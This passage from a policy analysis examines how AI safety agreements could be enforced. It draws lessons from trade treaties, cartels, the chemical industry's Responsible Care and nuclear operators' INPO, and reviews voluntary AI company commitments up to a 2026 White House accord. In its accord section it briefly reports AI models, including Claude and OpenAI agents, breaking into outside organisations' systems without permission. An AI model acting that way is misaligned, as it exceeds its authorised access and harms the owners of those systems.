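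| Middle-power coalition | A country stays outside or crosses a red line | Trade restrictions, rising to complete economic isolation, with force in extreme cases | All members at once | The United States and China can retaliate against members one by one |
| Finke | A member breaks the computing limit | Mainly damage to its reputation | Other governments, informally | The damage may be small compared with the gain |

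Some general evidence supports trade penalties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. But Fearon's argument about bargaining implies that governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, so adding penalties to a harder agreement might achieve less.

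### Free models at the border

Trager and colleagues propose that countries refuse goods if uncertified AI was used anywhere in their supply chain. This is close to the ban that the ozone treaty's members abandoned in 1993. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell from inspecting a car which AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues suggest chain-of-custody certificates, like those for sustainably harvested timber, as a possible solution. These might work for a few products, but a company that uses AI in all its office work would struggle to account for every use.

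Downloadable models are a further difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, roughly four times their proposed limit. Chinese developers have released many such models, and companies around the world already use them. An import ban takes little revenue from a developer that gives its model away. It mainly hurts companies that want to use the model, because they would have to pay for an alternative or break the law. A government could police large businesses and cloud providers but would struggle to stop private copying.

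Enforcement may also depend on a few large markets. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring every certified country to enforce the trade restrictions, as the ozone treaty did. Enforcement would then continue without a new political decision in each case. They concede that if a key country left, others might follow. In the earlier example, an agreement covering 80 percent of the market is stable, but if a country with 20 percent leaves, the remaining 60 percent is below the tipping point and every remaining member would do better to leave too.

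### Withholding chips

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but officials would refuse sales to non-members by default. MIRI argues that a coalition could deter countries outside the agreement from building superintelligence if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

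This seems plausible if both the United States and China belong. If China stayed outside, its own chip industry would limit the effect of a supply ban, and the ban would give it another reason to expand that industry. Better methods also reduce how many chips an outsider needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an outsider with only a tenth of the necessary chips would have enough in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, but those restrictions would not bind outsiders.

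The draft gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, far less time than the WTO allows. But it is weakest against the coalition's leaders, the United States and China. Both must agree before the coalition can order a surprise inspection, declare a violation or call for sanctions, so either could block a case against itself, as any accused country could under GATT. The draft does let a member act alone on credible evidence, even by force. But if China believed that the United States was cheating and the United States vetoed an inspection, China would have to choose between tolerating the risk and taking action that could start a war.

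Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for such an agreement yet, and they propose reaching it in stages.

### A coalition without the superpowers

Middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Chatham House describes its position as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. But ASML relies on American components, so the United States has leverage over the Netherlands.

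With 20 percent of the market, a coalition would be far below the tipping point in the earlier example. A country would lose 2 in trade if it stayed out, but would pay 3 and lose 8 in trade if it joined. The example exaggerates the coalition's difficulty, because a country might join out of fear of superintelligence, and members would not initially cut off all trade with outsiders. But early members would probably bear substantial costs before they could put much pressure on outsiders.

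The superpowers could raise those costs, since both showed in the 2025 tariff disputes how much pressure they can apply. Either could offer a coalition member a better trade deal for leaving or threaten to restrict its access to AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI already exposes middle powers to decisions made elsewhere. It recommends building enough capacity and choice to bargain with, but advises against breaking off valuable partnerships. The coalition's harsher penalties would require members to break off such partnerships.

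Applying penalties together would make it harder to single out one member for retaliation, and members could compensate any that suffered more than the rest. Neither measure would be enough if a superpower expected to build superintelligence within a few years and gain a permanent advantage from it. It might accept even complete economic isolation for a time, much as a country in the example stays out when giving up CFCs costs more than 10. The proposal therefore calls for acting early, before any government is that confident, and for reserving a right of self-defence in case trade penalties fail.

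### Leaving the agreement

A country that left the ozone treaty could face its trade restrictions on non-members. Countries have left other treaties that lacked such a penalty. Finke notes that the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change. The comparison is only weak evidence that trade penalties discourage withdrawal, because cheap substitutes also left countries with little reason to go back to CFCs.

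Finke would let a member leave an AI agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took the same time, so members could respond if an outsider began building one. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, and the departing country would also have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Losing the chips would remove much of the benefit of leaving, but a country determined to restart AI development would probably refuse to give them up or disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

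Finke also proposes an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when members could safely relax the limit. If members had not agreed by then, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. A fixed term may make governments more willing to sign, but developers that expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing to race. In the two-developer example, a known end date prevents cooperation altogether. Each developer will deviate in the last period because nobody can punish it afterwards, so neither has a reason to comply in the period before, and so on back to the first. A good chance of renewal would prevent this, so it would help members to decide on renewal long before the term ends.

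### Outsiders to a company accord

An accord between companies could use similar restrictions on a smaller scale. A chip maker or cloud provider that had signed could refuse to supply a frontier developer that had not. Like the ozone treaty, the accord could exempt any outsider that let an auditor confirm it met the same standards. The exemption would make the refusal look less like an attempt to shut out a competitor.

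The signers could postpone their most demanding obligations until companies with, say, two-thirds of frontier computing power had joined, so that a few careful developers would not have to hold back while most of their rivals carried on. The signers would still need governments to deal with a foreign developer that had its own supply of chips.

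## Sugar refiners, chemical makers and nuclear operators policing one another

AI developers are companies, so they cannot tax one another's goods or close a border to enforce an accord. But companies have kept agreements with one another for years without help from the courts. Price-fixing cartels are the best-documented examples, because prosecutors later obtained their records. Their agreements were illegal, so members could not sue one another for cheating and had to find their own ways to detect and penalise it. Other industries have tried to police their members' safety, with mixed results.

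### A rulebook for selling sugar

In December 1927 fourteen companies with nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States formed a trade association called the Sugar Institute. Their profit margins had been falling for several years, and secret discounts were common. Genesove and Mullin, in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, explain that the Institute enforced rules of trade that made price cuts easier to detect, but never fixed prices or set production quotas.

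Open price cuts posed little threat, because refiners announced their prices publicly and often matched one another's cuts within minutes, before customers had bought much sugar. A secret discount was more profitable, and almost any term of sale could hide one. A refiner could bill perfectly good sugar as water-damaged, overlook a late payment, or let a customer take delivery much later at an old, lower price. The Institute therefore made members report every sale of damaged sugar, give all customers the same time to pay, and deliver within 30 days. It also banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts.

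These rules cost the refiners money. Large buyers in Buffalo preferred to receive their sugar by barge rather than rail. The Institute would not allow barge deliveries, even at the higher rail price, because they would have made discounts easier to hide. AI developers might have to accept a similar sacrifice. A safety test that each company designs for its own models may be more informative than a common one, but outsiders can tell much more easily whether a company has skipped a common test.

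No rulebook could cover everything, so the Institute's members met every week to interpret theirs. They decided, for example, that a 30-day contract ended on the thirtieth day and not on the same date in the next month. They also had to keep closing loopholes, though each new way of cheating worked less well than the one before. When the Institute stopped refiners from storing sugar in customers' warehouses, some began using warehouses connected with brokers, and the Institute had to ban those too.

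### Investigating before retaliating

Louis Placé, a vice president of the McCahan refinery in Philadelphia, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on the Institute's meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. Only about six of his colleagues read them, so he could be candid. The notes describe in detail how the refiners dealt with suspected cheating.

In March 1929 American, a leading refiner, accused its rival Federal of giving a hidden discount by loading barges for free. Federal replied that its "free on board" price included loading. Both interpretations were arguable, and a price war would not have settled which was right. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove that the refiner Godchaux was selling to a forbidden broker. Placé concluded that the invoice reflected only Godchaux's bookkeeping. He still suspected Godchaux of planning to supply the broker,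 but the Institute told its members that the accusation had been a mistake.

The refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent, unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, which accept needless price wars to prevent cheating. A refiner caught giving a secret discount usually confessed or blamed a broker, then stopped, and the others took no further action. If a violation was open or persistent, the others only copied it. For example, when one refiner charged rail customers the lower barge rate, its rivals did the same. The South, where refiners were breaking many rules at once, was the only place where anyone threatened to abandon the whole code.

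The refiners also cared about who had authorised retaliation. When Godchaux caught Colonial using forbidden warehouses, it secretly broke the rules in response, and the other members condemned it. Secret retaliation is hard to tell from cheating. Savannah, which was losing sales to the Cuban refiner Hershey, took the matter to the Institute instead. The members agreed that a refiner could match Hershey's terms if it first announced the competitor and the exact territory. This escape clause resembled those in trade agreements, except that a refiner had to do little more than give notice to use it.

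The Institute raised refiners' profits even though its punishments were mild. The refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds of sugar, which more than doubled the share of the price that exceeded their costs. The new share was about three-quarters of its level in 1892, when a single company had 92 percent of the market. But higher prices attracted outsiders, and foreign refined sugar rose from less than half a percent of American consumption to 6 percent in the Institute's first year and almost 15 percent by 1933. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled most of the Institute's practices illegal.

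The refiners could be lenient because a secret discount to one grocery chain took only a few sales from each of them, and they could match it soon after finding out. If an AI developer gained a permanent lead by cheating, its rivals could not match it afterward. Developers could more easily adopt the practice of hearing the accused before retaliating, provided the hearing took days rather than months.

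Much of the cheating in sugar began with the brokers, who earned a commission on every sale and had more to gain from a discount than the refiners did. For this reason, one refiner moved the enforcement of delivery dates from its sales department to a separate office. Similarly, an AI company's product managers may have more to gain from an early release than the company has from breaking an accord. The signers could require that the staff who certify a safety test do not report to the managers waiting to release the model.

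### Overselling at a known price

In the early 1990s the five main producers of lysine, an additive that helps pigs and poultry grow, agreed on prices and a sales quota for each company. For 1992 the American company Archer Daniels Midland could sell 48,000 tons worldwide, and Cheil, the smallest member, 6,000. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the producers enforced these quotas. Each member reported its sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest producer, who prepared a monthly scorecard. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs.

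Producers of citric acid, which is used in food and cleaning products, had a similar system and also hired Swiss auditors to check the reports. In November 1991 they decided that one member, Haarmann and Reimer, should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Under a steelmakers' agreement from 1926, a country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton it produced above its quota and received $2 for each ton below.

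These penalties have several advantages over a tariff or a price war. Members know the amount in advance, and it grows with the size of the violation. The company that lost sales benefits from the penalty, so it has a reason to insist on it.

Harrington and Skrzypacz show why such a payment discourages price cutting. Suppose each of four producers pays 3 for every ton it reports selling, and the other three share the money equally. A producer that takes a one-ton sale from a rival pays 3 and loses the 1 it would have received from the rival's sale, so the sale costs it 4 on top of the cost of making the product. If all four sell the same amount, the payments cancel out.

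The weak point is that a producer can save 3 by hiding a ton, and some did hide sales. Ajinomoto concealed 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo gave instructions to hide 1,000 tons in its Thai business. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, members report honestly because the cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. So the cartel will sometimes collapse merely because demand was weak, as in Green and Porter's model.

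This works only if demand is fairly predictable. In a simple version of the model, where demand is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, four producers can cooperate if the highest possible demand is less than twice the lowest. With three producers, the highest must be less than three times the lowest. If everyone knew total demand exactly, honest reporting would be much easier to enforce, because false reports would not add up to the right total.

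An AI accord could use the same check for chips. Chip makers could tell an auditor how many advanced chips they had delivered, and the auditor could compare that number with the total that developers reported holding, after allowing for other buyers. This would check who has the chips, but not what they do with them. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that a company can prove a sale with an invoice, but no document can prove that it made no other sales. Likewise, a developer can show an auditor the tests it ran much more easily than it can show that it ran no secret training.

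Compensation could work for limits that developers might exceed by a little. For example, a developer that exceeded its computing limit by 10 percent might have to give other signers that much computing time for safety research. Settlement would have to be quick, though. Citric acid producers settled their accounts the following year, which was soon enough in a market that changed little.

### How long cartels last, and what ends them

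Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and just under a tenth lasted two years or less. Antitrust authorities broke up almost 80 percent, sometimes after a member confessed in return for leniency. Cheating was the main reason that only six ended, and those six had still lasted 7.7 years on average.

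Competition from outsiders also ended several cartels. Chinese producers of vitamin B6 raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned their agreement the following year.

About a third of the cartels had compensation schemes like the one for lysine, and these cartels were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. The 19 percent that retaliated against cheats were significantly more likely to do so. Retaliation may not have caused these collapses, because members probably retaliate most when an agreement is already in trouble. Companies that trust one another may also find it easier to agree on compensation. Still, the pattern fits the sugar refiners' experience that an agreement can survive a good deal of minor cheating, and it does not support the idea that frequent punishment keeps an agreement intact.

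The study also provides some evidence on patience. Cartels were more likely to collapse when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, though general interest rates made no difference in this sample. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), which covered more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013, did find that break-ups were more common when real interest rates were high. Both studies suggest that companies short of money make poor partners. In an AI accord, the signer most likely to cheat may be the one that needs an impressive new model to raise its next round of funding.

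These figures describe cartels that got caught. Most estimates put the share that authorities uncover at 10 to 33 percent, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. Cartels that fail within months are especially unlikely to reach a court, so the average of eight years is probably too optimistic for a new agreement. An earlier survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), put the average at about five years, with many cartels collapsing in less than one and some lasting for decades. It found that new competitors, or disagreements among members over how to adjust to changing conditions, ended cartels more often than cheating did. Conditions in AI change much faster than in vitamins or lysine, so the signers of an accord would have to renegotiate often.

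Cartel members could usually measure what they had agreed on. Tons of lysine, for example, are easy to count if the records are honest. Four-fifths of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) drew on about 20 European cases and found that cartels relied more on monitoring sales than prices.

### Responsible Care and the companies that joined it

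In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already poor, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. According to the policy researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

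The programme had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

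King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution, using the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could follow the plants from before the programme began. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

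King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of a dangerous poison counted for more than a pound of a mild solvent. They compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry. One set of estimates also accounted for lasting differences between companies. They found no evidence that members of Responsible Care had improved faster than other companies.

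The comparison could have missed some benefits. Responsible Care asked members to help their suppliers and customers improve, and if those companies polluted less as a result, the gap between members and non-members would shrink. The releases are also a poor measure of the programme's other aims, such as preparing for emergencies. Still, reducing toxic pollution was one of its main purposes, and six years should have been long enough for a large effect to appear.

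Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership can hide poor performance. If outsiders cannot tell which members are making an effort, a poor performer gains some of the others' good reputation without earning it, and may even face less pressure to improve than before it joined.

The threat of expulsion can deter companies that would join without meeting the standard. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a company with a bad record, and meeting the standard would cost it 6. For a company with a good record, membership is worth 2 and meeting the standard would cost 1. If nobody checks, the company with the bad record joins, ignores the standard and gains 5. Now suppose inspectors catch it 80 percent of the time, and expulsion leaves it 2 worse off than if it had never joined. Its expected gain is 0.2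 × 5 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.6, so it stays out. The company with the good record still joins and gains 1.

Lenox and Nash found some support for this in a 2003 comparison of four trade associations' environmental programmes. Programmes without real sanctions tended to attract heavier polluters, while a credible threat of expulsion helped to prevent this. Their result concerns which companies join and does not establish that expulsion makes companies pollute less. Expulsion could stop a careless AI developer from using the accord's good name, but the public would still be exposed to its models, just as a polluting factory outside a programme still pollutes.

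Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the association had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, and that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern about the industry.

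The rise in share prices may not be good news for safety. Barnett and King (2008) compare an industry's reputation to a common pasture, which any one company can ruin for the rest. A programme that calms the public protects this reputation even if the factories are no safer, and the companies then lose one of their main reasons to improve. An AI accord that reassured governments before anyone had checked compliance could have the same effect.

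### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other electricity companies realised that one more serious accident, at any company's plant, might lead the government to close all their reactors. Within months they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

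INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies, who know from experience what a badly run control room looks like. They spend about two weeks watching the staff and then grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but once a year it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting. A chief executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers whose own plants are at risk because of it.

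Companies with poor grades risk more than embarrassment. The companies jointly own an insurer that requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

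At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies worked only after the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that its top management was at fault, and the leading executives soon left.

The industry's automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Inspections also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The leak had gone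 on for years despite repeated inspections by both INPO and the NRC.

Peer inspection also posed less commercial risk to electricity companies than it would to AI developers. In INPO's early years most electricity companies were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so an engineer from another company could inspect a plant without learning anything that would help take away its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal of commercially valuable information. AI companies' inspectors would probably have to be independent specialists, perhaps including former employees of several developers who had agreed not to work for any of them for some time after an inspection.

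### Counting, inspecting and sharing the cost of accidents

The four arrangements differed in what members could measure, who checked, and whether anyone had a strong reason to apply a penalty:

| Arrangement | What members could count | Who checked | Who wanted a penalty | What one member's failure cost the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar Institute | Prices, terms of sale and late deliveries | The Institute's investigators and auditors | Refiners that had lost sales | Lost sales and lower prices |
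| Lysine and citric acid cartels | Tons sold | Members and outside auditors | Producers below their quotas | Lost sales and lower prices |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Toxic releases, but the programme set no limits on them | The companies themselves | Hardly anyone inside the industry | A worse reputation |
| INPO | Emergency shutdowns and other plant records | Visiting teams of engineers | Other operators, their insurer and the NRC | Possible closure of their own plants |

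AI developers can count some of what an accord might cover, such as chips, computing time and the days taken to report an incident, but they can't yet measure the quality of a safety test in the same way. An accord that required only "appropriate" testing would be close to Responsible Care's original codes. Inspectors could still judge quality, as INPO's teams do, but they would need regular access to the companies. Outside evaluators currently see mostly what developers choose to show them.

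A company that lost customers to a rival that skipped its tests would want the rival penalized, especially if the company received the money. It might also accuse the rival unfairly, so an independent body would have to judge the accusation. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can do to one another. Trade associations are poorly placed to police their members alone. Genesove and Mullin observe that a trade association has less power to audit its members than a company's head office has to audit its divisions.

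Developers do share some of the harm from one another's accidents. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict new laws for all of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, makes the general point that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. But chemical companies also had a shared reputation, and although it led them to set up a programme, it didn't give each of them enough reason to comply. Developers may also expect to gain from a rival's smaller accidents, since the rival's customers could switch to them. Other electricity companies could not expect to gain customers this way after Three Mile Island.

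Under American law, if the damage from a major nuclear accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to a fixed amount. The signers of an AI accord could agree to a similar levy, with larger shares for companies that did badly in inspections. Each developer would then lose money if another's carelessness caused a major accident, so it would have a reason to insist on proper inspections beforehand. The levy could not cover a catastrophe that cost more than the companies' combined resources, and it would do little to deter a developer that expected to be bankrupt, or far ahead of everyone else, by the time it had to pay.

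## The White House Accord of September 2026 and the promises before it

AI developers have made several rounds of safety promises, most of which resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program more than the nuclear operators' inspections. The closest they have come to a shared safety accord is the one-page document that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

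### One page and four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team must check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board of directors must receive all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

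The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into other systems. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

If a signer's model broke into a hospital's server next spring, the company would, on a literal reading, have broken its promise, because its controls did not ensure that this would never happen. The company could reply that its controls were robust and that no control is perfect. Sugar refiners met every week to settle such questions, but the AI companies have agreed to meet only to write standards.

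The accord sets no limit on the pace of development, although Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

The accord also states no consequence for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". A moral commitment of this kind relies on what Kovenock and Thursby called international obligation. In the two-developer example, that obligation did little to deter a violation that went unanswered for several periods.

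The companies agreed on the text quickly. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces it to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. By Fearon's reasoning, the speed is a slightly discouraging sign, though it could also mean that the terms required little of the companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

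Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others reached agreement, but neither company signed. Both companies build their own models and rent computing power to other developers, so the accord lacks two members that could have put pressure on a violator. No Chinese developer signed either.

### Dates for hiring auditors, but not for their findings

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December it agreed dates with the six companies, which Stan sets out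 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
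| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and review whether it is complying |

The dates make the accord much easier to check. If a company names its auditor, the public can tell whether it hired one by the end of the year. The commitment to a board meeting is weaker, because a company only has to "aim" to hold one and can miss the date without breaking its word.

None of the dates is a deadline for results, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work. The auditors will be in place a month before the companies need to have minimum standards, though they could use that month to help write the standards. Because the standards are internal, each of the six companies may write different ones, and an auditor could truthfully report that a company with weak standards was meeting all of them. The deadlines also don't settle how much of an audit the public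 will see, or what a company must do if its auditor finds that the controls don't work.

Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the companies' leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A federal agency could announce its verdict to everyone, as the third party in Park's model does. The same article mentions that California passed a law on audit standards in September, which might eventually set a common standard for what counts as an audit.

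Executives may ignore the internal teams. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A new team would have changed this only if it could delay a test or a release, or take its objections straight to the board. The accord does at least require the board's committee to make sure problems get fixed.

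### A rule, some evidence and no penalty

The accord goes further on the rule than on the other three things an enforceable agreement has to settle. Its requirements to have a team, an auditor and a committee are clear enough to enforce, but the requirement that matters more for safety, that the controls be good enough, is too vague to enforce.

The accord could provide stronger evidence of compliance than most earlier promises, because an auditor inside the company can see what outsiders cannot. But this will be monitoring rather than verification until the other signers can see the findings and agree on what they mean.

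The accord has no penalty. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company loses nothing under the accord by missing the new dates. Trump could still retaliate against a company that embarrassed him, for example over government contracts. But a company cannot weigh a penalty that nobody has described, and an improvised one may depend more on politics than on what the company did. Trump may also be reluctant to punish a leading American developer. He said on the day of the signing that the race with China would have a winner, a loser and no "second place".

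It is also unclear who would enforce the accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission matters because failing to hire an auditor is not a crime, whereas the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. It could bring a similar case against a developer that advertised independent audits it had never commissioned. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, became FTC chairman in 2025, so he is probably familiar with the idea.

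Private lawsuits are another possibility. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sacks argues that liability law will punish careless companies. Safety advocates reply that it does so only after the damage is done.

The signers have no agreed way to respond to one another's violations. Under a trade agreement, an injured country can withdraw its own concessions, but each company is supposed to keep the accord's six promises whatever the others do. The advantage is that one company's violation does not release the rest. The drawback is that the companies most likely to notice a rival's lapse can do little about it except complain.

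### The promises of 2023, 2024 and 2026

Four of the six signers had made a similar promise three years earlier. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted in July 2023. The companies agreed, among other things, to test systems before release, partly through independent experts; to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); and to publish reports on what their systems could and could not do safely. The only enforcement was the administration's promise to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Nine more companies, including Nvidia and Apple, joined later.

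At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The group was more international than the 2023 signatories and included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. These promises were much more specific than those of 2023 because they set a deadline for a document that anyone could look for.

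In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Officials and leading developers agreed on the details in August, but the administration decided not to publish them. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but neither term is clearly defined (Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt. Because the rules are unpublished, rivals and journalists cannot tell whether a company has broken them.

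Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord.

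| Promise | Rule | Evidence | Penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight broad promises | Companies' own public reports | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework by February 2025 and stop if risks are intolerable | The frameworks themselves | None | None |
| Pre-release review, August 2026 | Unpublished | Government testing | None announced | Officials run the tests, but companies need not take part |
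| White House accord, September 2026 | Four layers of controls, with dates for setting them up | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors to each board | None | A task force with no stated power to punish |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Testing "where appropriate" and incident alerts | Alerts from signers | None announced | None |

The sources of evidence have improved since 2023, while the last two columns have barely changed.

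### How well companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored each of the sixteen companies on its public disclosures. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent.

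The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, not that the weights were unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private, but a promise cannot support a penalty if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it. An auditor could confirm that the protection exists without revealing those details to potential thieves.

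The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. OpenAI might have tested its models just as much without them, and a company with a large communications department can score well by writing more down.

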